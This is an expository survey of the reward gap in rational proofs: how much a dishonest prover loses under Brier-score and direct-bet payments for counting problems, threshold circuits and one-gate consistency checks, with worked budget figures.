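# The reward gap between honest and dishonest provers in rational proofs

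## What the reward gap measures

A rational proof is a way of buying an answer that the buyer cannot check. The seller, or prover, has a great deal of computing power. The buyer, or verifier, has little, and would take far too long to work out the answer alone. The verifier runs a quick random test on the prover's response and pays an amount that depends on the result. With the right payments, the prover earns most on average by telling the truth. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced the idea by adapting an older model in computer science, in which the all-knowing Merlin proves things to King Arthur, who is honest but short of time. In the 2012 version, Arthur pays Merlin for the proof.

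The reward gap is the difference between what an honest prover can expect to earn and the most a dishonest one can expect. In some protocols it is at least a sixth of the largest possible payment, and in others it is worth far less than the smallest coin. The size of the gap matters to a prover who has to pay for computing time. It also matters when the prover is a model that learns from sampled rewards, because noise can hide a small difference.

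### An example with two balls

Suppose the verifier cannot tell red from green and holds two balls that are identical except perhaps in colour. The verifier asks the prover, who has normal sight, whether the colours differ, and the prover answers "same" or "different".

If the prover answers "same", it receives 1/2 and the protocol ends. If it answers "different", the verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether they changed places. The verifier runs this test twice. The prover receives 1 if both replies are right and 0 otherwise.

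If the colours differ, the prover sees every swap and always passes. If they are the same, the prover has to guess, and gets both guesses right with probability 1/4. The expected payment is the average over the coin tosses, so a prover who falsely answers "different" has an expected payment of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4.

| The truth | Expected payment for "different" | Expected payment for "same" | Cost of lying |
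|---|---|---|---|
| The colours differ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The colours are the same | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In both rows, the prover earns more by telling the truth, which makes this a rational proof. Its reward gap is the smaller of the two losses from lying, 1/4, because the gap must hold on the worst input. The second round of the test is necessary because with a single coin toss, a false "different" would earn 1/2 on average, as much as a true "same", and the prover would have no reason to prefer the truth.

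The payment rule comes from *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015), which uses it with a test that a false "yes" passes with probability at most 1/3. A false "yes" therefore lowers the expected payment by at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

### The difference from a classical proof

Without the payments, the coin-toss test is a classical interactive proof, the kind of protocol from which rational proofs developed. In such a proof, the verifier accepts or rejects a claim, and the protocol must be complete and sound. Completeness means that a prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim with probability above 1/3.

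A rational proof gives up that protection. In Chen, McCauley and Singh's version, the verifier adopts the prover's answer whatever the result of the test, which affects only the payment. A prover who says "different" and then fails both rounds still gets the verifier to record "different". Only the prover's desire for money discourages this.

A verifier can do very little work if the prover is rational. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, by Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, explains that a classical verifier has little hope of checking the answer if it leaves part of the string unread, because flipping one unread bit changes the right answer but most likely not what the verifier sees. A rational verifier can ask for the number of ones, look at one bit chosen at random, and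 pay the prover according to how well the stated number predicted that bit. But the penalty for a wrong count can be very small. In a closely related example from the paper, a prover whose count is off by one loses only 2/n², out of a largest payment of 2.

Rational and classical proofs can both be described by the probability that the verifier accepts. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) use extra coin tosses to turn a protocol with payments between 0 and 1 into one that pays only 0 or 1. A payment of 0.7, for example, becomes a payment of 1 with probability about 0.7. If a payment of 1 counts as "accept", the expected payment is the probability of acceptance, and the reward gap is the difference between the probabilities that the verifier accepts an honest claim and a dishonest claim about the same input. Classical proofs have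 a stricter requirement, because one pair of thresholds must separate all true claims from all false ones. A rational proof therefore converts into a classical one when the expected payments on all the "yes" inputs are noticeably far from those on all the "no" inputs, but many rational proofs lack this separation.

### How little a lie may cost

Azar and Micali's original definition is short. Write f(x) for the right answer on input x, y for any wrong answer, and R for the random payment, which lies between 0 and a constant budget c. They require

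E[R(x, f(x))] > E[R(x, y)],

where E stands for the expected value. The truth has to earn strictly more, and the definition has no lower limit on how much more. Their own protocol for counting the solutions of a logical formula shows how far this can go. It pays by the Brier score, a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one, and with n variables a count that is off by one costs about 1/4ⁿ of the budget.

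Chen and colleagues point out in the 2015 paper that every such protocol has a loss of at least 1/2 raised to some polynomial in n, because the verifier computes the payment in polynomial time. In that time, it can toss only so many coins and write only so many digits, so all expected payments are multiples of some tiny unit, and any two different ones differ by at least that unit. This minimum seems to offer little reassurance, because the unit may be far below a trillionth of a cent.

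A perfectly rational prover would pursue any extra reward, however small, but real provers probably wouldn't. Chen and colleagues give this as a main obstacle to using rational proofs in practice. An honest prover may earn only "a fraction of a cent more" than a dishonest one, and a lazy prover may return a default answer unless the truth pays better by some minimum amount. Some provers ignore small sums, while others calculate that the work costs more than it brings in.

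According to Campanelli and colleagues, a prover who gives a wrong answer with probability ε loses at least ε times the gap. A prover who tosses a coin over a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the guaranteed loss is only half the gap. Guessing is more profitable if finding the true answer costs more than the guess loses. If the budget is one dollar and the gap is 1/4ⁿ with n = 20, half the gap is less than a trillionth of a dollar, which is less than any real computation costs. A bad guess might lose much more, but the protocol guarantees only this minimum.

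Computer scientists sort gaps by how they behave as the input length n grows:

- A constant gap stays above some fixed number however long the input is.
- A noticeable gap is at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. It may shrink, but only at a polynomial rate.
- A negligible gap shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p.

| Gap | Kind | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | constant | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
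| 1/n² | noticeable | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 1/4ⁿ | negligible | 0.00000095 | about 9 × 10⁻¹³ | about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

A constant gap is also noticeable by these definitions. Chen and colleagues use "negligible" a little differently, for any protocol that guarantees at least an exponentially small loss. Every rational proof meets that condition, including those with a noticeable gap.

### Three definitions of the gap

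Once researchers wanted a minimum loss for the prover, they had to decide what should trigger it. A prover can send a false message and still lead the verifier to the right answer. Suppose the question is whether at least 50 of 100 bits are ones. If the true count is 60 and the prover reports 61, the verifier still correctly answers "yes".

Azar and Micali's 2013 follow-up set the strictest requirement. As Chen and colleagues restate it, a prover who uses any strategy short of the best one must lose more than 1/α(n) in reward, where α is a constant or a polynomial. This applies to the prover who reports 61 and to one who makes a mistake anywhere else in the protocol. The guarantee would be valuable, but Guo and co-authors objected, and Chen and colleagues repeat, that it seems too strong for many sensible protocols to meet and that Azar and Micali's own protocols fail it.

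Requiring every deviation to lower the prover's expected payment noticeably is difficult, because a prover can deviate very rarely. Suppose it follows the protocol except with probability 1/2ⁿ. If payments lie between 0 and 1, the deviation lowers its expected payment by at most 1/2ⁿ, which is negligible, and does the verifier almost no harm.

Guo and co-authors tied the loss to how often the verifier is misled. If a prover's strategy leads to a wrong answer with noticeable probability, at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, then the prover must lose a noticeable amount, at least 1/q(n) for some polynomial q. A strategy that leads to wrong answers less often than that doesn't have to lose anything. They wrote this definition for rational arguments, a variant of rational proofs in which the prover's computing power is also limited. Such a prover might have a tiny chance of breaking the cryptography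 that the protocol relies on, so the definition also allows a dishonest prover to earn negligibly more than an honest one.

Chen, McCauley and Singh consider only whether the prover's answer is right. The prover states this answer at the start, and if it is wrong, the expected payment must fall short of the best possible by more than a set amount. If the answer is right, false messages later in the protocol may reduce the expected payment only slightly. Chen and co-authors say that any protocol with a gap in their sense also satisfies the definition of Guo and co-authors, but not the other way round.

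For a buyer who only wants a correct answer, this last version seems the natural one, and it gives a single number to compare. In symbols, with x running over the inputs of length n:

gap(n) = min over x of { E[honest payment on x] − max E[payment for a wrong answer on x] }.

The maximum is taken over every strategy that ends in a wrong answer, including strategies no realistic prover could carry out. In *Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* (2019), which credits Guo and co-authors with introducing the reward gap, the honest server is an efficient quantum computer, but the formula explicitly allows the dishonest server unlimited computing power. The gap may therefore be larger against dishonest provers with realistic computing power.

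When several provers each try to maximize their own payment, the definition has to change again, because a wrong answer might cost one of them a lot and the others nothing. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) requires only that, after a wrong answer, some of the provers lost at least a set amount of their own payment in some part of the game by not playing their best strategy.

### Comparing gaps at a fixed budget

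A reward gap means little unless the budget, the largest payment the protocol can make, is also known. Multiplying every payment by n² turns a gap of 1/n² into a gap of 1, which costs the verifier more without improving the protocol.

For this reason Chen and colleagues hold the budget constant, with payments between −1 and 1 in the 2015 paper and between 0 and 1 in the 2018 one. (Converting from the first scale to the second halves every loss.) Azar and Micali's later work lets the budget grow. The abstract of *Super-efficient rational proofs* (Azar, 2014) describes a verifier with a polynomial-size budget who can penalise a lie "by a large quantity". A larger penalty does not by itself make the result stronger, because multiplying every payment by n² turns a loss of 1/n² on a budget of 1 into a loss of 1 on a budget of n² without otherwise changing the protocol. The fair comparison is the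 gap per unit of budget, after rescaling all payments to lie between 0 and 1.

The recent paper *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, by Campanelli and Datta, measures a dishonest prover's loss as a share of the honest prover's reward rather than of the budget, and requires that share to be noticeable. The two measures can differ. When the balls in the example are the same colour, a lie costs a quarter of the budget but half of the honest prover's reward.

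Many papers call the reward gap a "utility gap". In Chen, McCauley and Singh's papers, a protocol has a "γ(n) utility gap" when a wrong answer reduces the reward by more than 1/γ(n). A larger utility gap is therefore a weaker guarantee. A utility gap of 100 means a loss above 0.01, a utility gap of 1,000 means a loss above only 0.001, and an "exponential utility gap" is the weakest guarantee of all. The 2019 paper on quantum servers instead uses "1/γ reward gap" for a loss of at least 1/γ, so a larger number means a larger loss.

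## Counting satisfying assignments

Azar and Micali built their first rational proof for a counting problem. The verifier has a logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false. An assignment gives every variable a value, so there are N = 2ⁿ assignments. The verifier wants to know how many of them satisfy the formula, meaning that they make it true.

The verifier can easily test one assignment by putting in the values and evaluating the formula. Testing every assignment soon becomes impractical, because each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. #SAT is the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. It belongs to #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when a computer can quickly check any single one. Azar and Micali showed that a protocol for #SAT can be adapted to every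 problem in #P.

### One message and one test

The protocol has three steps:

1. The prover states a count y. The verifier reads this as a claim that a share q = y/N of the assignments satisfy the formula.
2. The verifier picks one assignment at random, with n coin tosses, and tests it. Let b be 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.
3. The verifier pays the prover 2 − 2(b − q)².

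The prover sends only the answer and does no work beyond finding it. The verifier's work is proportional to the formula's length. Relying on the prover's self-interest lets the verifier obtain the count for any formula from a single message, which a classical one-message proof cannot do under standard assumptions.

The payment is a rescaled Brier score, which was introduced to grade weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). One wet day cannot show whether a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain was right. But a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome is smallest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. In the protocol, the prover is the forecaster, and the random assignment takes the place of the weather.

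A scoring rule sets payments for stated probabilities. It is proper if stating the true belief maximizes a forecaster's expected payment, and strictly proper if every other statement has a lower expected payment. Paying 1 − |b − q|, which uses the plain difference instead of its square, is not proper. If 3/8 of the assignments satisfy the formula, an honest prover would expect about 0.53, while a prover who claimed that none did would expect 0.625. Paying the logarithm of the probability that the prover gave to the actual outcome is strictly proper, but this payment has no lower limit, so the prover might have to pay the verifier an enormous sum. Azar and Micali chose the Brier score because it stays within a fixed range.

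### What a wrong count costs

Let p be the true share of satisfying assignments. The test gives b = 1 with probability p and b = 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected payment is

2 − 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(p − q)².

The prover controls only the last term, which vanishes when q = p, so stating q when the true probability is p lowers the expected payment by 2(p − q)². Morimae and Nishimura (2018), in *Rational proofs for quantum computing*, give the general formula, in which the loss is the sum over all outcomes of the squared difference between the true and stated probabilities. Here there are two outcomes, and each contributes (p − q)². The largest possible payment is 2, so the loss per unit of budget is (p − q)².

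The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" is small enough to work out in full. It has 8 assignments, of which 3 satisfy it. The table shows the payments divided by 2, so that they lie between 0 and 1.

| Stated count | Payment if the tested assignment satisfies the formula | Payment if it does not | Expected payment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 0.609 | 0.859 | 0.766 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.938 | 0.750 | 0.016 |
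| 4 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.391 |

A gross lie costs a large part of the budget, and a count that is off by one costs 1/64 of it. With more variables, the cost of a gross lie stays about the same, but being off by one changes the stated share by only 1/N and so costs 1/N², or 1/4ⁿ. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 assignments, and the losses look like this:

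| Error in the count (n = 20) | Loss per unit of budget |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| a tenth of all assignments | 0.01 |
| half of all assignments | 0.25 |

The reward gap is the loss in the first row, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent on a budget of a million dollars.

A verifier can roughly estimate the count without a prover by testing a few thousand random assignments. Morimae and Nishimura point out that sampling cannot give the exact count, because that would take exponential precision. The verifier therefore needs the prover for the last digits, where the payment gives almost no incentive to be honest.

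### The best payment from one random assignment

No other scoring rule penalizes small errors more heavily than the Brier score, as long as the payment lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the stated count and the result of one random test. This follows from an elementary argument that is not taken from any of the papers named here.

Fix a stated count k. Suppose that the verifier then pays a on average if the tested assignment fails and c if it satisfies the formula. When the true share is p, the prover expects

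(1 − p)a + pc = a + (c − a)p.

This is a straight line when plotted against p, with slope c − a. The slope lies between −1 and 1 because a and c both lie between 0 and 1. Each possible report has its own line.

If the reward gap is g, the line for k must be at least g above the line for k + 1 when the true count is k, and at least g below it when the true count is k + 1. The difference between the lines therefore changes by at least 2g while p moves by only 1/N, so their slopes differ by at least 2gN.

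The slope has to rise by at least 2gN² over the N such steps from a count of 0 to a count of N, but it can rise by only 2, from −1 to 1. So g is at most 1/N².

The Brier score reaches this limit exactly. Its line for the stated share q has slope 2q − 1, which rises from −1 to 1 in N equal steps. A rule that penalized errors more heavily around one count would need a larger change of slope there, leaving less change for the other counts. The verifier cannot ignore those counts, because short formulas can produce them. The condition "the assignment, read as a binary number, is smaller than k" can be written as a short formula with exactly k solutions.

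Testing more assignments helps, but not enough. Suppose two formulas differ on a single assignment, so their counts differ by one. A verifier who learns about the formula only by testing m random assignments will notice the difference only if one of them is the assignment where the formulas differ, which happens with probability at most m/N. By similar reasoning, the gap is at most m/N. For a formula with 100 variables, a billion tests would leave the gap below 10⁻²¹. Azar concludes in the 2014 thesis that, under standard assumptions, problems of this kind need an exponential budget even if the verifier also studies the text of the formula.

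### A direct bet on the majority

Sometimes the buyer only wants to know whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. In Azar and Micali's method, the verifier uses the Brier score to pay for the count, then compares the count with half of N. If exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula and the prover claims one more, the verifier reaches the wrong verdict and the prover loses 1/4ⁿ of the budget, as before.

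Having the prover bet on the verdict itself works better. Morimae and Nishimura use such a bet for yes-or-no questions that a quantum computer can answer. For a formula, the prover says "yes" or "no" and the verifier tests one random assignment. The prover receives 1 if the result matches the answer and 0 otherwise. If a fraction p of the assignments satisfy the formula, the expected reward is p for "yes" and 1 − p for "no", so the prover does better by choosing the majority side.

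In Morimae and Nishimura's setting, the verifier's random test is never equally likely to support both answers. With formulas, an exact tie is possible, and both answers then earn 1/2 even though the correct answer is "no". A bonus of 1/N for answering "no" breaks the tie.

| Satisfying assignments | Right answer | Expected payment for "yes" | Expected payment for "no" | Cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
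| N/2 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/N | 1/N |
| N/2 + 1 | yes | 1/2 + 1/N | 1/2 | 1/N |
| 3N/4 | yes | 3/4 | 1/4 + 1/N | 1/2 − 1/N |

The gap is 1/N, or 1/2ⁿ. The bonus raises the budget slightly above 1, so the exact gap per unit of budget is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). At n = 20, this is about a millionth of the budget, roughly a million times the gap for the count. With a million-dollar budget, the smallest penalty rises from a tiny fraction of a cent to about 95 cents.

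The argument about slopes explains the improvement. A payment for the exact count has to fit N + 1 lines between slopes of −1 and 1, so neighbouring lines are almost parallel. The bet uses only two lines, which can have the steepest slopes available. It also penalises a wrong verdict more when the count is far from a tie. If 60 per cent of the assignments satisfy the formula, a wrong "no" costs the prover about 0.2 of the budget under the direct bet. Under the Brier score, the prover can get the same wrong verdict by stating a count of exactly half, which costs only 0.01.

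Morimae and Nishimura warn that a prover who learns the test result before answering can repeat it and collect the full payment. If the prover answers first, the verifier can cheat instead by hearing "yes", pretending that the test came out "no", and keeping the money. They suggest that the verifier first commit to its result cryptographically, so that it cannot change the result later and the prover cannot read it before answering. The protocol's security then depends on the cryptography.

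A gap of 1/2ⁿ is still negligible, and Morimae and Nishimura give a simple reason why one-bit answers cannot do much better. Suppose that the prover sends only "yes" or "no", that the budget is constant, and that the right answer pays noticeably more. The verifier could then find the right answer without the prover. It could run its own test many times as if it had received "yes", average the payments it would have made, and do the same for "no". A polynomial number of runs would be enough to show which answer pays more, and so which is right. A one-bit protocol of this kind can therefore have a noticeable gap only for questions that the verifier could answer alone, and most computer scientists believe that the majority question isn't one of them.

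The trick fails when the prover sends a long message, because the verifier can't try exponentially many messages. Even so, *Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* reported in 2019 that every existing protocol with one quantum server, one round and a bounded reward had an exponentially small gap.

### Paying the prover to do the work

A prover that has not yet done the calculation must also choose whether to do it or guess. Economists and computer scientists have looked for scoring rules that, within a fixed budget, give the strongest incentive to do the calculation.

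The problem of how to reward students for careful peer review motivated *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's model, a forecaster starts with a prior belief and can make an effort to learn more. Payments must lie between 0 and 1, and the best rule is the one under which learning raises the forecaster's expected payment the most. That increase is also the largest cost of effort the forecaster would accept.

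For a single quantity, the best rule is a bet on whether the outcome will lie above or below its expected value under the prior belief. Li and colleagues call the rule V-shaped because the graph of the forecaster's expected payment is lowest at the prior and rises in a straight line on either side. If the prior is 1/2 and the outcome is yes or no, the rule is the direct bet on the majority, without the bonus.

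Suppose the prover knows that either 49 or 51 per cent of the assignments satisfy the formula, thinks the two equally likely, and must calculate which is true. Under the direct bet, its expected payment is 0.50 without the calculation and 0.51 with it, a gain of 0.01. Under the Brier score, with payments between 0 and 1, its expected payment is 0.75 if it states one half and 0.7501 if it calculates and states the true share, so the gain is only 0.0001, a hundredth of the gain under the direct bet.

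Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the Brier score may give a gain of as little as c² where the best rule gives c. They also show that for any rule the designer fixes without knowing the forecaster's prior, there are cases in which the best possible gain is c and the fixed rule gives at most 32c². By this worst-case measure, the Brier score is within a factor of 32 of the best fixed rule.

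Under the bet, every report on the same side of the prior receives the same payments, so the prover has no reason to state the correct count. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper scoring rule restores a strict preference for the truth. This helps little with counting, because if the Brier score receives only a hundredth of the budget, a count that is off by one loses the prover only a hundredth of 1/4ⁿ.

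A prover can also learn the count gradually by testing random assignments. *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020), which reports joint work with Eric Neyman and Matt Weinberg, studies an expert who buys random samples at a cost of c each and stops when the next one is no longer worth its cost. Noarov's approximation, applied to the Brier score with a budget of 1, has the prover stop after about √(p(1 − p)/c) samples, where p is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Suppose a formula has 20 variables, half of the assignments satisfy it, and each test costs a billionth of the budget. The prover stops after roughly 16,000 tests, with a count that is typically wrong by about 4,000. Testing all 1,048,576 assignments would cost about a tenth of one per cent of the budget, and the extra accuracy would raise the expected reward by far less than that.

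Noarov looks for the rule that makes such an expert most accurate, holding the average payment fixed instead of the maximum. A broad class of smooth rules has a unique best one. Under every rule in the class, the expert's average error shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of the sampling cost when that cost is small, so halving the error requires samples to be sixteen times cheaper. A better rule changes only the constant of proportionality.

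All these calculations assume that the prover cares only about the average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show that without this assumption the Brier score can fail to encourage honest reports. In their example, an analyst who believes a project has a 75 per cent chance of success and says so receives 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Stating 50 per cent guarantees a payment of 75, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

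When the penalty for a small lie is tiny, even slight risk aversion can outweigh it. Suppose a prover with Liu and Saona's form of risk aversion is almost indifferent to risk, and would accept 0.499875 of the budget for certain in place of an even chance of all or nothing. If three quarters of the assignments satisfy a formula with 20 variables, this prover does best by stating a count about 98 below the true one.

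Liu and Saona prove that only two kinds of rule remain proper at every degree of risk aversion in their model. Except when the forecaster reports complete certainty, the payment under the first kind doesn't depend on the report, and the second kind pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. Apart from its small bonus, the direct bet belongs to the second kind.

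A buyer can still get the exact count from a risk-averse prover by randomizing over fixed prizes, a method Liu and Saona mention from earlier work on eliciting exact probabilities. Chen, McCauley and Singh's conversion to payments of 0 or 1 would do this here, with the Brier payment as the chance of winning the whole budget. A prover who maximizes expected utility then tries only to maximize that chance, however much it dislikes risk, and reporting the true count gives a chance 1/4ⁿ higher than reporting the nearest other counts.

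## Threshold circuits and the budget that a fixed penalty needs

The gap for counting satisfying assignments is tiny because a formula has exponentially many assignments. If the verifier only wants to count the 1s in a list of n bits, the same payment rule has a far larger gap. Azar and Micali used this in 2013 to design protocols with very fast verifiers, and Azar's 2014 thesis calculates the cost of these protocols in dollars.

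### A single threshold gate

A threshold gate takes n bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. It is an AND gate when k = n, an OR gate when k = 1, and a majority gate when k is just above n/2. For a single gate, Azar and Micali reuse the counting protocol with input bits in place of assignments. The prover claims that y of the bits are ones. The verifier reads one input bit b at random, pays the prover 2 − 2(b − y/n)², and takes the gate's output to be 1 if y is at least k.

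As before, a prover who misstates the count loses twice the squared error in the stated share. The smallest loss is therefore 2/n² out of a maximum payment of 2, which is a noticeable gap of 1/n² per unit of budget. The worst case is a true count just below the threshold, where an error of one changes the verdict. The prover loses more for a wrong verdict when the true count is further from the threshold. If 80 of 100 bits are ones and the threshold is 50, the prover has to understate the count by 31 and loses almost a tenth of the budget.

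The verifier needs only logarithmic time, or time proportional to the number of digits in n. For a list of a million bits, it tosses 20 coins to choose a position, reads one bit and does arithmetic on 20-digit binary numbers. Squaring these numbers takes slightly longer than logarithmic time, so Azar replaces the square with another random draw. The verifier draws a bit c, which is 1 with probability y/n, and pays 1, plus twice the probability that the prover's statement gave to b, minus the probability that it gave to c. The expected payment stays the same, but the largest single payment rises from 2 to almost 3, which lowers the gap per unit of budget by about a third.

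To make every lie cost at least $1000, Azar multiplies all payments by 1000n². For n = 100 the multiplier is 10 million, so the largest payment is $20 million and the smallest loss is $2000. Half that multiplier would be enough, since it makes the smallest loss exactly $1000 and lowers the largest payment to $10 million. An honest prover expects at least three quarters of the largest payment, so even with the smaller multiplier the verifier would expect to pay at least $7.5 million to learn whether the number of ones among 100 bits reaches the threshold.

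Part of this expense comes from paying for the exact count, which a verifier doesn't need if it only wants the gate's output. The direct bet from the previous section also works here, with prizes set so that "0" and "1" would be equally attractive if the number of ones were halfway between k − 1 and k. A simple calculation, which is not in the thesis, gives a gap of about 1/n for a majority gate and at least 1/(2n) for any other threshold. For n = 100, a $1000 penalty then needs a budget between $100,000 and $200,000, depending on the threshold.

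All these penalties depend on the prover not knowing in advance which bit the verifier will read. Campanelli and Datta studied what happens if a hash of the prover's message picks that bit, a common way to avoid interaction. They describe a prover that can choose which threshold gate to make a claim about. If 50 of 100 bits are ones, it falsely claims that the count reaches 51, then 52 and so on, using the gate with that threshold each time, until the hash picks a 1. Each attempt works half the time, so all 50 fail about once in 10¹⁵ cases. The successful lie earns more than 1.5, the expected payment for an honest count, so the penalty disappears.

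### Circuits with several layers

A threshold circuit feeds the outputs of threshold gates into further threshold gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input bit to the final output. For example, a circuit of depth 2 might have an output gate that reads the outputs of 100 other gates, each of which reads 100 input bits.

The prover first states how many of the 100 lower gates output 1. The verifier picks one of these gates at random, but can't find its value by reading a single bit, so it runs the one-gate protocol on it. The prover states how many of the chosen gate's inputs are ones, and the verifier reads one of those inputs and pays the prover for the count. This count also determines the chosen gate's value, which the verifier uses to pay for the prover's first count, the one for the output gate.

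The prover therefore supplies the result that determines part of its own payment. Suppose it has falsely claimed that all 100 lower gates output 1, and the verifier picks a gate with 49 ones and a threshold of 50. If the prover reports 50 ones, it loses only 0.0002 on the chosen gate but raises its payment for the output gate from 0 to 2.

Azar shrinks the payment for the output gate until the prover loses more than it gains from this kind of lie. Multiplying that payment by 1/(2n²), or 1/20,000, limits the gain to 0.0001, half of what the prover loses by lying. The prover will then report the chosen gate truthfully, so the statement about the output gate is tested against a truthful report.

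An error in that statement now costs the prover very little. A prover whose count is off by one loses 2/n² times 1/(2n²), which is 1/n⁴. In a circuit of depth 3, the new output gate's payment has to be small even compared with 1/n⁴. Each layer multiplies the budget for a fixed penalty by about 2n², so the budget for depth d grows in proportion to n²ᵈ.

| Depth | Budget for a $1000 penalty, 10 inputs per gate | Budget for a $1000 penalty, 100 inputs per gate |
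|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $200 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $4 quadrillion |

The last figure is many times the world's annual output, although the budget is polynomial in n for any fixed depth. Direct bets would reduce the growth to nᵈ, because each extra layer would multiply the budget by at most about 4n. The $4 quadrillion would fall to at most about $32 billion.

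Guo and co-authors gave a version in which the prover sends only one bit per layer, the output of the current gate. According to Inasawa and Yasunaga's *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (2017), the verifier treats a claimed output of 1 as a statement that k of the gate's inputs are ones, and a claimed output of 0 as a statement that k − 1 are. Payments shrink by a factor of 1 + 2m² with each layer towards the output, where m is the largest number of inputs to any gate. For m = 100 the factor is 20,001, almost the same as in the table.

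With two inputs per gate the factor is only 9, so even a circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of n needs a budget polynomial in n. That budget is still impractical, since a $1000 penalty requires roughly $1.5 trillion for a circuit with about 1,000 input bits and 10 layers.

Inasawa and Yasunaga also consider a verifier who wants to pay as little as possible. In their example circuit, the expected payment is 15/8 for one lower gate and 7/8 for another, so a verifier who only pretends to choose at random can save money. In their solution, the prover and verifier each contribute a random number to the choice. The prover commits to its number cryptographically before seeing the verifier's, so neither can steer the result.

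### Checking one gate of a written-out circuit

A longer message allows a much simpler test. In the second protocol in Azar's thesis, the prover writes down the value of every gate in a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The verifier picks one gate at random, reads its value and those of its inputs, and pays $1000 if they are consistent and nothing otherwise. An AND gate, for example, must have the value 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1. The input bits also count as gates, and the verifier checks those against the real input.

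An honest prover always receives the full amount. If the prover writes a wrong output, at least one gate must fail the check. If every gate passed, all the input bits would be right, so the gates that read them would be right, and so on up to the output. With S gates, the verifier finds a faulty one with probability at least 1/S. The prover can keep the risk to exactly 1/S by changing only the output gate, since no other gate depends on it. So the gap per unit of budget is 1/S, and a $1000 penalty needs a budget of $1000 × S.

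A standard circuit that counts the ones among 100 bits and compares the count with a threshold has about 1,000 gates, so the budget is about $1 million, a tenth of what the Brier payment needs. The difference grows with depth. If each threshold gate is replaced by such a circuit, a circuit of depth 3 with 100 inputs per threshold gate and a million input bits has about 10 million gates, and the budget is $10 billion instead of $4 quadrillion. But the prover has to send 10 million bits instead of a few short numbers, and the verifier must be able to look up any of them once the prover can no longer change them.

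The verifier must also be able to quickly find which gates feed into the chosen one. Azar also covers circuits in which the verifier can only check whether a suggested connection exists. In that case, the verifier picks three gates at random and pays nothing unless two of them are the inputs of the third. This lowers the gap to about 1/S³. With 1,000 gates, a $1,000 penalty would need a budget of about a trillion dollars, which still counts as polynomial.

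Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that every existing protocol with a logarithmic-time verifier had a gap that shrinks polynomially, and that a constant gap is hard to achieve when the verifier can't read the whole input. For some questions it is impossible, such as the earlier question of whether n bits contain an odd number of ones. Suppose the verifier reads at most q of the bits. Flipping one bit turns the honest prover's replies into a lie, but they earn the same payment unless the verifier reads that bit. Averaged over all strings and positions, the chance of that is at most q/n. Honest payments before and after the flip have the same average, so the gap can't be larger than q/n. If the verifier reads 20 of a million bits, a $1000 penalty needs a budget of at least $50 million under any payment rule.

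### What a polynomial budget can buy

Azar identifies exactly which yes-or-no questions have rational proofs with a polynomial budget and a fixed penalty, for three combinations of verifier time and message length.

| Verifier's time | Length of messages | Rounds | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| logarithmic | logarithmic | a constant number | uniform TC⁰ |
| logarithmic | polynomial | one | polynomial time with parallel queries to NP |
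| polynomial | polynomial | one | polynomial time with parallel queries to MA |

TC⁰ consists of the questions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can answer. "Uniform" means that a simple rule generates the circuits, so the verifier can find a gate's inputs in logarithmic time. Chen and colleagues mention that the class includes dividing integers and multiplying long lists of numbers. Only questions in this class have proofs of this kind, because messages and coin tosses of logarithmic length leave only polynomially many possibilities. A threshold circuit can go through them all, add up the payments and find the prover's best reply.

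NP contains the questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as whether any assignment satisfies a formula. Suppose a polynomial-time computer can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers NP questions correctly. The queries are parallel if the computer must submit them all before it receives any answers. For example, it could find the size of the largest group of mutual friends in a social network by submitting one query for each possible size, asking whether a group of that size exists.

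To report whether a formula with m clauses is satisfiable, the prover sends an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible and states how many it satisfies. The formula is satisfiable if that number is m. The verifier pays if the assignment satisfies a random clause, and adds a Brier payment that scores the stated number against another random clause. The Brier payment has to be about 1/(2m) of the main payment, so that the prover can't gain by sending a worse assignment. A dishonest prover may then lose only about 1/m³ of the budget, or a millionth for 100 clauses.

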